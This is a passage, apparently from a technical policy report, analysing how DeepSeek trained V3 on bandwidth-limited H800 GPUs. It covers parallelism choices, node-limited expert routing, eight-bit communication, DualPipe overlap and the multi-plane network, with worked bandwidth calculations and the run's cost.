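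The same arithmetic suggests why a slower link would hurt DeepSeek more than a developer of a large dense model. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token, spread over 61 layers, and is about 7,000 numbers wide. Splitting its layers eight ways would leave each GPU with 0.43 microseconds of arithmetic per token and layer in the forward pass. The all-reduces would take 0.11 microseconds on an H100 and 0.25 on an H800. If they did not overlap with the arithmetic, the forward pass would take 25% longer on the H800 than on the H100, compared with 14% longer for the 405-billion-parameter model. This is only an illustration because it ignores the separate traffic between experts, but a mixture-of-experts model does so little arithmetic per token that the same reduction in link speed slows it more.

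*Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) reports training a 12.1-billion-parameter model on 16 A800 GPUs, whose NVLink runs at the same speed as the H800's. Under an ordinary schedule, utilization was 46–47% with each layer split across four GPUs and the model cut into four pipeline groups, but 32% with each layer split across eight GPUs and only two groups. Fewer groups should have meant less idle time in the pipeline, so the extra communication probably caused the drop. Splitting a layer across eight GPUs instead of four halves each GPU's arithmetic but raises the data it sends by a sixth. An H800 would probably lose more utilization, because it does three times as much arithmetic as an A800 in the time its link takes to send a byte.

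Developers can recover some of this. *Domino* (2024) divides the work into slices so that the GPUs can exchange the results of one slice while they calculate another. It also argues for spreading tensor parallelism over several nodes because an H100 server's network cards together carry 400 GB/s, which it calls comparable to NVLink's 900 GB/s. But the 400 GB/s is a one-way total for eight GPUs, while the 900 GB/s is a two-way figure for one GPU. In one direction, each GPU gets 50 GB/s over the network and 450 GB/s over NVLink. At 50 GB/s, the 115 KB in the worked example would take 2.3 microseconds to send, longer than the arithmetic takes.

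### The other kinds of parallelism

The H800's bandwidth limit barely slows pipeline parallelism. If the 126 layers are split into 14 groups of nine, each on its own node, each group takes about 18 microseconds of arithmetic per token in the forward pass. If each GPU then sends an eighth of the output, or 4 KB, to the next node, the transfer takes 0.08 microseconds over InfiniBand, less than half a per cent of the arithmetic time. The data crosses NVLink only if two groups share a node.

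*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), which modelled three-month runs of various sizes, also finds that when network bandwidth is the bottleneck, pipeline parallelism needs the least communication in small runs. Tensor parallelism needs less in large runs, because the communication needed to split a layer grows more slowly than the number of chips. A developer with slow links can therefore rely on pipeline parallelism only up to a certain run size.

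In the 405-billion-parameter example, the slower NVLink also doesn't affect data parallelism between nodes. Each GPU in a node holds a different eighth of every layer, so it exchanges gradients only with the matching GPUs in other nodes, over InfiniBand. If a model is small enough for every GPU to hold a full copy, the GPUs in a node first add up their gradients over NVLink, then exchange the total with other nodes. *How to Think About GPUs* calculates that on H100s the NVLink stage can run at 514 GB/s and the network stage at 413 GB/s, so the network is the bottleneck. With the H800's 200 GB/s in the same formula, the NVLink stage drops to 229 GB/s and becomes the bottleneck, and the exchange takes 1.8 times as long. With a larger batch, the exchange still takes up a smaller share of the step.

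How much H800s slow expert parallelism depends on where the experts are. If they are all in one node, the all-to-all exchange runs over NVLink and takes 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s. If they are spread over two nodes, InfiniBand is the slower path and determines the exchange time for both chips. By the same chapter's formulas, going from one node to two makes the exchange take 4.5 times as long on H100s but only twice as long on H800s. DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over several nodes, so InfiniBand limited that traffic more than NVLink did.

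### What observers expected in 2023

The estimates from the months after the H800's launch are out of date, but they shaped the view that the export rule had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* warned in March 2023 of "a significant performance hit", reasoning that slower transfers lengthen training. They do, but only to the extent that the transfers do not overlap with computation.

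In May Reuters reported that, according to industry experts, the H800 would probably take 10–30% longer on some AI tasks than Nvidia's fastest US chips and could double some costs (reprinted in BusinessToday as *China's AI industry barely hampered by US chip export rules*, 2023). The range is similar to the results for the worked example without overlap, which were 5–21% for a whole step and up to 30% for the forward pass. This is weak support, because the story doesn't include the tasks or the method behind the estimate.

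The doubled costs are harder to explain by time alone. If transfers and arithmetic don't overlap, k reaches 2 only when transfers over NVLink take four times as long as the arithmetic on an H100, and nobody would choose to train that way. If they do overlap, k reaches 2 when the transfers take nearly as long as the arithmetic. The experts may have been thinking of badly suited workloads, or of prices.

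Tencent's figures from April 2023 compare its new H800 cluster with its own previous cluster, not with H100s, so they don't show how much the slower link delays training. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* reports that the company had cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from 50 days to 11 on the same data, and expected the new cluster to cut it to four. The projected fall from 11 days to four implies a 2.75-fold speedup, while Jiemian gives the gain in computing performance as threefold and Yicai Global's *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* gives it as four times the previous level.

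If the older cluster had used the same number of A100s, the H800's faster arithmetic alone would have cut training from 11 days to about three and a half, so four days would be about 15% longer than perfect scaling allows. But Tencent's announcement, as reported, gives no chip counts for the two clusters, and rounding to whole days could account for much of the gap. The H800 cluster also had a fast network between servers. Tencent Cloud lists its speed as 3.2 terabits per second (Yicai Global reports terabytes), which is eight 400-gigabit cards per server, the same as in DeepSeek's nodes.

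Nobody seems to have published a benchmark that runs the same training job on H800s and H100s. The closest substitute is a comparison in *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* of two export-compliant chips with opposite weaknesses, the A800 and the H20. A schedule that hides communication raised utilization by up to 12% on the A800s but helped much less on the 16 H20s, which spent less time waiting for communication. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the H20's lower arithmetic speed and higher bandwidth.

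## Reducing the data sent over the slow links

DeepSeek reduced the data V3 sent over the H800's links in three ways. It trained without tensor parallelism, limited the number of nodes each token could be sent to, and sent some numbers in eight bits instead of sixteen. V3's mixture-of-experts design added traffic but greatly reduced the arithmetic.

### Doing without tensor parallelism

The previous section roughly calculated that splitting V3's layers across the eight GPUs of a node would have lengthened the forward pass by about 59% on an H800, if the transfers did not overlap with the arithmetic. Keeping the layers whole removes this traffic.

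Developers use tensor parallelism to save memory as well as time, since splitting a layer across eight GPUs means each one stores only an eighth of the layer's parameters. DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, and according to its V3 technical report (DeepSeek, 2024), those savings made tensor parallelism unnecessary.

The largest saving comes from spreading the experts across GPUs instead of copying them to every one. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and 58 of V3's 61 layers have 256 experts, so the experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek divided the layers among 16 pipeline groups of 64 GPUs and spread each layer's experts across its group's GPUs, four to each. Only the other 17 billion parameters, most of them for attention, need a copy on every GPU in their group.

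By this count each GPU holds about 1.7 billion parameters, or twice that with the second copy that DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, requires. In the number formats DeepSeek used, each parameter takes up 12 bytes, including its gradient and running averages. Both copies together take up about 40 GB, half the chip's memory.

The other half has to hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. DeepSeek discarded some that were easy to recompute and stored others in eight bits. It also kept the running averages in 16 bits instead of 32, and moved a smoothed copy of the parameters, which it used to judge the model's progress, to the server's main memory. Recomputing the discarded results adds some arithmetic, which DeepSeek calls minor without giving a figure.

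The slower NVLink made this choice more valuable, but the choice would probably have been worthwhile on an H100 too, where the same calculation gives a slowdown of about 26%.

### Less arithmetic, more traffic

Each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers has a shared expert that processes every token and 256 other experts. A router scores how well each of the 256 matches the token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, and training takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what the dense 405-billion-parameter model needs.

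The eight chosen experts may be on eight different GPUs. V3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, or 14.3 KB at 16 bits each. Sending a copy to each expert and returning the results takes 115 KB each way, so each layer needs 229 KB per token in the forward pass and as much again in the backward pass. If all this data crossed the inter-node network at the 40 GB/s that DeepSeek counts as usable, the forward transfers would take 5.7 microseconds per token and layer, compared with about 3.4 microseconds for the arithmetic at 400 trillion operations per second.

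This design made sense for DeepSeek because it saved so much arithmetic and because there were ways to reduce the traffic, but a developer who cared only about slow links would not choose it.

The tokens also have to be spread evenly across the experts. If the router sent too many to one expert, the GPU holding it would fall behind and the rest would wait. DeepSeek gives each expert a small positive or negative adjustment that affects only the router's choice. After each training step, it lowers the adjustment by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underloaded ones. Developers more often add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too strong a penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek kept only a very weak penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance.

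### At most four nodes per token

DeepSeek placed each layer's 256 experts in eight groups of 32, one group per node. If a token's eight experts are on eight different nodes, the token crosses the inter-node network eight times. Zhao and colleagues write the time this takes as 8t, where t is the time to send one token over InfiniBand.

Two changes reduce the data sent between nodes. The first is forwarding, in which a token crosses the inter-node network once for each node it has to reach, and the receiving GPU passes it over NVLink to whichever GPUs in that node hold the chosen experts. The GPUs in the node then add up their experts' results and return a single total. A token whose experts are on M nodes therefore adds Mt of inter-node traffic, however many experts it uses on each.

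The other change, which DeepSeek calls node-limited routing, caps M at four, so the total is at most 4t. The router adds up the two highest scores on each node and keeps the four nodes with the largest sums. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts from the 128 on those nodes.

The cap can keep a token from reaching its best expert. Suppose that expert scores 0.9 but the next best expert on its node scores only 0.1, for a sum of 1.0. If four other nodes each have two experts that score 0.6, each of those nodes has a sum of 1.2, and the token goes to them instead.

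The cap accounts for only part of the drop from 8t to 4t. If a token's preferred experts were scattered at random, they would fall on 5.3 nodes on average, so forwarding alone would cut the crossings from eight to 5.3. The cap would cut them to four, a further saving of about a quarter. Under the same assumption, it would change the choice of experts for about four tokens in five at each layer. Real preferences are not random, and a model trained under the cap can adapt to it, so the true proportion of tokens affected could be quite different.

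Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, give a general formula for this traffic. The bytes sent between nodes per token in a forward pass are

2 × b × d × L × m

where b is the number of bytes per number, d the width of the model, L the number of mixture-of-experts layers and m the average number of other nodes that a token reaches. A token that uses eight experts cannot reach more than eight nodes, so beyond a certain size, spreading the experts over more machines adds no traffic per token.

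Forwarding works only if NVLink can keep up with the network. DeepSeek got 160 GB/s from NVLink in one direction, 3.2 times InfiniBand's nominal 50 GB/s. While one token arrives from another node, NVLink can forward 3.2 copies of the previous one, enough for 3.2 experts per node. Over four nodes, this allows 12.8 experts per token, which DeepSeek rounds to a maximum of 13 without increasing communication time. The calculation uses NVLink's achievable speed but InfiniBand's advertised speed. If InfiniBand ran at the 40 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues count as usable, the ratio would be four and the maximum 16.

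V3 sends each token to eight experts, an average of two per node when they are spread across four nodes. Data arrives over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, so forwarding two copies of it within the node takes 100 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The H800's slowed NVLink provides 160 GB/s, so InfiniBand limited this traffic and NVLink had spare capacity.

### Eight bits out, sixteen bits back

DeepSeek also used fewer bits for some of the numbers it sent. It sent tokens to their experts in eight bits per number and returned the results in sixteen, because it judged that the results needed the precision. The backward pass follows the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues say eight-bit numbers cut the communication volume by half, but that applies only to the outward trip. Over the round trip, the volume falls by a quarter, from four bytes per number to three.

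The table adds up the savings for one token in one layer of the forward pass, across the eight experts the router chooses. It counts every copy as crossing the inter-node network, though about one in eight would stay on the token's own node.

| Method | Copies each way | Data (KB) | Time at 40 GB/s (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per expert, 16 bits | 8 | 229 | 5.7 |
| One copy per node, no cap (random choice) | 5.3 | 152 | 3.8 |
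| One copy per node, at most four nodes | 4 | 115 | 2.9 |
| The same, with eight bits on the outward trip | 4 | 86 | 2.2 |

Together the measures cut the traffic by more than 60%. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting both passes, sending the data in the first row for all of them would have kept each GPU's network card busy for about 56 days, slightly longer than the roughly 54 days the whole run lasted. Sending the data in the last row would have taken about 21 days.

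Even after these cuts, DeepSeek says communication takes about as long as computation. The table is consistent with that. At 800 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for mostly eight-bit arithmetic, the calculation for a full step takes about 5.1 microseconds per token and layer, and the transfers take 4.3.

DeepSeek could send eight-bit numbers because it also did most of its matrix multiplication in eight bits. An eight-bit number has at most 256 possible values. Software normally multiplies a whole matrix by one scaling factor so that its largest number just fits the format, and a single extreme number then leaves only a few of the 256 values for all the others. DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for each run of 128 numbers within a token and for each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an extreme number reduces precision only within its own run or block.

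The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up eight-bit products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with random matrices, so it moved the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 additions. The H100 presumably needs the same correction, since DeepSeek attributes the problem to the Hopper design that both chips share.

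DeepSeek tested the method by training two models in both eight-bit and sixteen-bit precision and comparing the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. One model had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on around 0.9 trillion. The loss differed by less than 0.25% for both models, which DeepSeek regards as within the normal variation between training runs.

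The comparison is good evidence, but the larger model had only about a third of V3's parameters and trained on about 6% as many tokens, so a gap could still open later in training. This kind of method can easily fail. In another test, DeepSeek used one scaling factor per 128-by-128 block for the gradients passing back through the layers, and a 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning its training broke down, in a run of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients vary too much between tokens to share a factor.

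### The format DeepSeek dropped

The results returning from the experts now make up two thirds of the traffic, so DeepSeek looked for a way to shrink them too. Zhao and colleagues describe a format that takes the logarithms of 128 numbers, divides the range between the smallest and the largest into equal steps, and stores each number as a count of steps. This spreads the steps more evenly over values of very different sizes.

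DeepSeek tried the logarithmic format on dense models of around 7 billion parameters, applying it to the output of each layer's sub-blocks to imitate what experts send back. With eight bits, it trained more accurately than either of the standard eight-bit formats. With ten bits, it did about as well as the 16-bit numbers V3 uses. Sending the experts' results back in ten bits would have cut the round trip from 3 bytes per number to 2.25, a further 25%.

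DeepSeek did not adopt the format because the H800 is slow at logarithms and exponentials. Converting the numbers while sending them could add 50–100% overhead to the exchange, far more than the format would save. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to build the conversion into hardware.

V3's successor, DeepSeek-V4, uses the same split between eight and sixteen bits (DeepSeek, 2026). Its largest model also reduces the traffic per operation by making each expert wider. The arithmetic an expert does for a token grows with its inner width, but the data it receives and returns does not. At three bytes per round trip, an expert does two operations per byte for each unit of inner width. V3's experts, with a width of 2,048, do 4,096 operations per byte, and those of the largest V4 model do 6,144.

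### Does the four-node cap make the model worse?

DeepSeek has published no figure for how much the cap lowers the model's quality. Zhao and colleagues report validating the routing method on small models and then, with a little tuning, on large ones, but the only error they report from those tests is for eight-bit training. They then did a single full training run, so there was no full-size V3 without the cap to compare with.

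*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes limits of this kind as explicitly trading quality for less communication, because they can exclude the expert that suits a token best. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), however, reports that different ways of arranging the routing gave equal quality with each of three scoring functions. That makes it believable that the loss of quality is small, but the result is about routing in general and doesn't show how a four-node cap affects a model with 671 billion parameters.

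For V4, DeepSeek removed the cap on the number of nodes and redesigned how it divided the work so that training stayed efficient. The company gave no reason. The effort suggests that the cap had a downside in earlier models, although DeepSeek may have dropped it only because it was awkward to combine with the rest of the new design.

*Communicate the Change* measures the accuracy lost when a different method cuts expert traffic further. A token's numbers change little from one layer to the next, so the method sends a full copy only every few layers and a compressed version of the change at the layers in between. It also compresses the results on their way back. In a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the traffic between nodes by 58% and lowered the average score on 18 benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points. The researchers added the compression to an already trained model, and a model trained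 with it from the start might lose less.

### Would the same design make sense on an H100?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought the company would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimizations if it had had H100s. He describes the H800's handicap as a lack of memory bandwidth, but he evidently means the bandwidth of the links between chips, since the H800's memory is as fast as the H100's.

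Most of the measures in this section would also help on an H100. The mixture-of-experts design cuts arithmetic by a factor of about ten on any chip, and Thompson himself mentions the belief that GPT-4 was built this way, though OpenAI faced no export limits. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the theoretical speed of both the H100 and the H800. By the time DeepSeek published its report on V3, Nvidia had announced that Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's, would support similar fine-grained scaling factors in hardware, so the technique is useful beyond the H800.

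Forwarding tokens over NVLink works less well on an H800 than on an H100 because the export limit slowed the H800's NVLink. The method replaces slow transfers between nodes with fast ones inside them, so it helps less when the difference in speed is smaller.

Traffic between nodes is a problem for H100 owners too, since their InfiniBand cards are no faster than DeepSeek's were. Liu and colleagues cite Perplexity, an American AI company, which measured DeepSeek-V3 answering users on 128 GPUs in H100 nodes. Exchanging tokens with the experts took about 60% of the time spent on each layer, and 32% after Perplexity overlapped the exchanges with computation. These percentages would not be exactly the same in training, which uses different batch sizes.

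Thompson's argument is stronger on where DeepSeek put the experts. The H100's faster NVLink gives a developer more reason to keep all of a layer's experts inside one node, so that this traffic avoids the inter-node network. With V3's 16 pipeline groups, each GPU would then hold 32 experts per layer, and the parameters with their gradients and running averages would take up nearly all of its 80 GB, even before DualPipe's second copy. The developer would have to split the model into many more pipeline groups, each with fewer layers, and accept more idle time at the start and end of each batch. It is unclear whether this would beat DeepSeek's arrangement, but it is a real alternative that the H800's slower NVLink made less attractive.

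He may also be right that DeepSeek would have bought more chips instead of optimizing so hard. These measures took a lot of engineering, including low-level code that uses part of each GPU to run the exchanges, and that work is easier to justify when a company cannot buy more computing power. But this argument is about how many chips DeepSeek could get, and it would also apply to a shortage of H100s.

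## Hiding communication behind computation, and the network between servers

After these cuts in traffic, V3's ratio of computation to communication was still about 1:1, which DeepSeek attributes to the expert traffic between nodes. GPUs that alternated between the two would take about twice as long on that work as GPUs that only calculated. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by doing both at once. Its DualPipe schedule usually gives the GPUs something to calculate while data is moving, and DeepSeek reserved part of each GPU to keep the data moving.

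### Working on two micro-batches at once

For each mixture-of-experts layer, a GPU does four jobs, each of which needs the output of the one before. It computes attention, sends the tokens to their experts (the dispatch), runs its own experts on the tokens it has received, and returns the results (the combine). A GPU that handles one micro-batch (a small portion of the batch) at a time therefore has nothing to calculate while the tokens are in transit.

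DualPipe has each GPU handle two micro-batches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. DeepSeek splits the work for each into the four jobs and interleaves them, so that the GPU calculates for one micro-batch while the network carries the other's tokens, and then the micro-batches swap. The transfers between pipeline groups also run in the background.

Overlapping a forward pass with a backward pass works well because both send the same amount of data, but the backward pass does twice the arithmetic. At 800 trillion operations per second, V3's forward pass needs about 1.7 microseconds of arithmetic per token and layer, and its backward pass 3.4. Each needs about 2.15 microseconds of transfers. If a GPU overlapped two forward passes, they would take 4.3 microseconds, limited by the network. Two overlapped backward passes would take 6.8, limited by arithmetic, for a total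 of 11.1. Two mixed pairs take 10.2, because each pair has enough arithmetic to hide its transfers. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's public training software, compares the same two options and also finds less room to hide transfers behind forward passes alone.

For each layer, the backward pass calculates the gradients that the preceding layer needs before it can continue the pass, and the gradients for the layer's own parameters, which aren't needed until the end of the step. DualPipe separates the two calculations, as the earlier ZeroBubble schedule does, so it can delay the parameter gradients until the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data.

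### Filling the pipeline from both ends

DualPipe also shortens the idle time that pipeline parallelism causes at the start and end of each step. It sends half the micro-batches from the first group of GPUs to the last and the other half in the opposite direction, so both ends have work from the start. This requires each GPU to hold two parts of the model, one for each direction.

DeepSeek compares the idle time per step with that of two older schedules. In 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), each group alternates between forward and backward work, and the other is a version of ZeroBubble. Let G be the number of pipeline groups, F the time one group spends on a micro-batch's forward pass, B the time for its backward pass, W the part of B that goes on parameter gradients, and D the time for an overlapped forward and backward pair. The idle time is then

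- 1F1B: (G − 1) × (F + B)
- ZeroBubble: (G − 1) × (F + B − 2W)
- DualPipe: (G/2 − 1) × (D + B − 3W)

This example uses V3's 16 groups and measures time in units of one forward pass's arithmetic. The backward pass takes two units of arithmetic, one of them for parameter gradients. The table shows the idle time with no communication and with 1.5 units of communication in each pass, which makes the overall ratio of arithmetic to communication 1:1. It assumes that the older schedules don't overlap communication with arithmetic and that DualPipe overlaps them perfectly.

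| Schedule | Idle time without communication | Idle time at a 1:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 45 | 90 |
| ZeroBubble | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | 14 | 24.5 |

DeepSeek writes that DualPipe is more efficient even without a heavy communication burden. It is clearly more efficient than 1F1B, but in this example it barely beats ZeroBubble until there is communication to hide. None of the three formulas depends on the number of micro-batches, so a developer can make the idle time a smaller share of the step by running more micro-batches.

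DualPipe needs more memory because it stores two copies of the parameters instead of one and, with 16 groups, about a sixteenth more intermediate results. DeepSeek does not consider the second copy a significant increase in memory use, because it spreads the experts over 64 GPUs. By the count in the previous section, though, the second copy takes up about 20 GB, a quarter of the chip's memory.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DualPipe's two-way traffic is unnecessary. In a variant called DualPipeV, each GPU holds one group of layers from the front half of the model and one from the back half. A micro-batch passes along the GPUs through the front half, then returns through the back half, tracing a V. Each GPU still has forward and backward work to pair, but every layer sits on one pipeline group instead of two, so with the same number of groups,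 each GPU would store half as many parameters as under DualPipe.

### What the overlap was worth

Zhao and colleagues timed the parts of a V3 training step on 2,048 GPUs. The step took 19.93 seconds. Overlapped forward and backward passes took 13.95 seconds of that, or 70%. The GPUs spent 3.6 seconds on passes at the start and end of the step that had nothing to overlap with, and 2.06 seconds idle. Updating the parameters took most of the rest.

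Those timings allow a rough estimate of how much time DualPipe saved on DeepSeek's cluster. If communication and arithmetic each filled the 13.95 seconds, doing them in turn would have lengthened the step by another 13.95 seconds, to about 34 seconds, or 1.7 times as long. The true figure could be higher, because the idle time would also have grown, or lower, because the 1:1 ratio is approximate. This estimate doesn't measure the slowdown caused by the export rule, since H100 owners would also gain from hiding this traffic.

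For V4, DeepSeek gives a rule for when computation can hide communication completely: the chip's operations per second, divided by its bandwidth, must not exceed the operations the model does for each byte it sends. For each token and layer in a full training step, V3 does about 4.1 billion operations and sends about 172 KB between nodes, or roughly 24,000 operations per byte. At the 40 GB/s that InfiniBand delivers in practice, the transfers stay hidden as long as each GPU does no more than about 950 trillion operations per second. The H800's peak is slightly above that limit with 16-bit numbers and about twice the limit with eight-bit numbers, so V3 could stay within it only because real training runs below the peak. A faster network would have shortened the step very little.

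DeepSeek applies the rule to the experts of its largest V4 model and finds that a chip needs 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to keep communication hidden. This measure is stricter because it counts each copy of a token as a separate transfer and leaves out the arithmetic for attention. By this measure, a chip with the H800's eight-bit peak needs about 320 GB/s. A developer who kept all the experts inside one node could hide the traffic at full speed over the H100's NVLink (450 GB/s each way) but not over the H800's (200 GB/s). DeepSeek argues that adding bandwidth beyond the required amount brings diminishing returns, and it encourages chip makers to aim for that balance instead of raising bandwidth without limit.

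Independent measurements show smaller gains, as expected when communication takes up less of the step. University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026) describes a training system that can run DualPipeV. On a model with about one billion parameters, DualPipeV trained 13% faster than 1F1B in the same system. On a nine-billion-parameter model, it was 10% faster than a more elaborate 1F1B schedule and 6% faster than that 1F1B schedule in Megatron, Nvidia's framework. The accompanying paper, *Piper* (2026), reports an overall improvement of 6–30% across the systems it compares.

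Overlapping communication with computation also creates problems. The expert traffic and the gradient exchange between copies of the model can compete for the same network, where they may slow each other down if they run together, or one may arrive late if they are queued. DeepSeek also warns that a chip running its arithmetic units, memory and network at full load at the same time can hit its power limit and slow down.

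DeepSeek has used DualPipe since V3. *mHC* (2025) describes a design that passes several streams of data from layer to layer instead of one, which increases the traffic between pipeline groups. DeepSeek extended DualPipe to hide the additional transfers, and reports that in V4 the new design lengthens the overlapped work by only 6.7%.

V4 also overlaps communication with computation inside a single micro-batch. The software divides the experts into small waves and starts calculating as soon as one wave has its tokens, instead of waiting for all of them. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times where fast responses matter most. Overlap can at most double the speed, so 1.96 is close to the limit.

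### The cores that move data

Nvidia groups a GPU's arithmetic units into processor cores called streaming multiprocessors. The H800 has 132 of these cores, and DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of them, about 15%, to move data during training.

These cores do work that no other part of the chip could do at the time. They forward tokens from InfiniBand to NVLink and add up the experts' results on the way back. They also copy data between the memory used by the network cards and the memory used for calculations, put it in the right order, and convert it between number formats.

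DeepSeek divided the 20 cores into ten channels. In each channel, some threads (independent sequences of instructions) send data over InfiniBand, others forward it to NVLink, and others receive it. The software moves threads between these tasks as the load changes. DeepSeek wrote some of the code in the GPU's low-level instruction language and tuned the size of each transfer automatically, so that the traffic would disturb the calculating cores as little as possible. According to DeepSeek, 20 cores are enough to use the full bandwidth of both InfiniBand and NVLink.

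Reserving 20 of the chip's 132 cores for moving data lengthens computation by at most 18% where arithmetic limits the speed, because 112 cores do the work of 132. This is much less than the near-doubling that DualPipe avoids. It is still wasteful, because it leaves idle those cores' matrix-multiplication units, the most valuable part of the chip for training.

DeepSeek therefore asked chip makers for a separate processor to handle communication, either on the GPU or in the network, and gave Nvidia's SHARP, which adds up numbers inside the network, as an example. It also asked for a single interface to InfiniBand and NVLink, so that a program could send data to any GPU in the cluster without managing the forwarding itself. Zhao and colleagues add that such hardware could detect when several experts in one node need the same token and send it only once.

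DeepSeek has since reduced this overhead in software. For inference, it already let the network cards move the data directly, without using the cores. The documentation for the current version of *DeepEP*, its communication library, says it is designed for "zero or minimal SM occupation" (SM stands for streaming multiprocessor). An H100 cluster with the same network between nodes would also have had to forward the data, so DeepSeek would probably have had much of this overhead even without the export rule.

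### Eight networks in parallel

The export rule did not cover the network between nodes, so DeepSeek could put V3's heaviest traffic there. Each node's eight InfiniBand cards together carry 400 GB/s in each direction. Each node also reads stored data through a separate Ethernet card, which keeps that traffic off the training network.

Clusters usually connect their nodes with layers of switches. Each GPU's network card plugs into a lower-layer switch, and upper-layer switches connect the lower ones. With 64-port switches, each lower switch can use 32 ports for GPUs and 32 for the upper layer, and each upper switch can connect to 64 lower ones. Two layers therefore connect at most 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs. A larger cluster normally needs a third layer, which costs more and adds delay.

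DeepSeek instead built eight separate two-layer networks, which it calls planes. The first GPU in every node connects to the first plane, the second GPU to the second plane, and so on. Each plane can connect 2,048 GPUs, for a theoretical maximum of 16,384. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' cost estimates, made with a published method for comparing networks.

| Network | Maximum GPUs | Switches | Estimated cost (million dollars) | Cost per GPU (dollars) |
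|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-layer network | 2,048 | 96 | 9 | 4,390 |
| Eight two-layer planes | 16,384 | 768 | 72 | 4,390 |
| One three-layer network | 65,536 | 5,120 | 491 | 7,500 |

The eight planes cost about 40% less per GPU than a three-layer network, but DeepSeek's cluster was too small to save much, because its 2,048 training GPUs would just have fitted on one ordinary two-layer network at the same estimated cost per GPU. DeepSeek did benefit from keeping the planes separate, since congestion on one does not spread to the others.

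The drawback is that GPUs in different positions in their nodes are on different planes. Data going from the first GPU in one node to the fifth GPU in another has to change planes inside a node, over NVLink or the slower PCIe connection, which adds delay. The delay matters in inference. In training, DeepSeek's software already sends each token to the GPU in the same position in the target node and forwards it from there, so tokens never have to cross between planes.

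To check that this layout did not slow training, DeepSeek rearranged its own cluster into a single plane and trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with each layout. The cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens a day with eight planes and 272.52 billion with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 0.1% difference to normal fluctuation and measurement error. They also found almost no difference in all-to-all exchanges on 32 to 128 GPUs. In a separate test of the kind of exchange V3 uses in training, each GPU sent more than 40 GB/s over the eight planes, close to the capacity of its network card.

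The comparison is convincing about the layout, but both networks used the same cards at the same speed, so it does not show how V3 would train on a slower network. The balance rule suggests that training would slow quickly as bandwidth fell. If the export rule had also limited the cards to 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of their speed, each GPU would have had 10 usable GB/s. The transfers would then take about 17 microseconds per token and layer, compared with 5.1 microseconds for the arithmetic at 800 trillion operations per second. Even with perfect overlap, the work that fills 70% of V3's step would take more than three times as long, unless DeepSeek found further ways to cut the traffic.

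### Public code

DeepSeek published much of this software during one week in February 2025. According to *DualPipe Explained* (Zhang, 2025), it released DeepEP, the communication library, and a library for eight-bit matrix multiplication in the first few days. DualPipe followed on the fourth day, along with a tool for balancing the load between experts and records of how long each operation took. DualPipe is still public on DeepSeek's GitHub page. The original *DeepEP* documentation describes the forwarding between InfiniBand and NVLink that V3 relied on and a setting for the number of cores to reserve.

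Others have built on DeepSeek's work. LMSYS (2026) uses DeepEP for expert parallelism in SGLang, its software for running trained models. NVIDIA developed a version called Hybrid-EP inside the DeepEP project and reports 14% higher throughput than the original for DeepSeek-V3. Megatron now includes a schedule similar to DualPipe, though the University of Washington researchers did not find one in the version they tested. Developers of other chips can use the same idea without DeepSeek's code. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which covers a model trained on Huawei's Ascend processors, describes a different schedule that overlaps 95% of communication with computation.

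A state that had to train on chips like the H800 would therefore not need to reinvent these methods, which shortens the preparation part of its breakout time. It would still have to fit them to its own model and cluster, and mistakes in doing so can lose most of the gain. When the University of Washington group tested DualPipeV in TorchTitan, another public framework, throughput rose by only 3%, compared with 13% in the group's own system. The group attributes the difference to work that TorchTitan unintentionally ran in sequence instead of in parallel.

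## What DeepSeek-V3's training run achieved and what it cost

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, with most of the communication between GPUs taking place during computation. Pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 2.664 million GPU-hours on the 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek then used 119,000 GPU-hours to teach V3 to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a figure that made headlines in early 2025.

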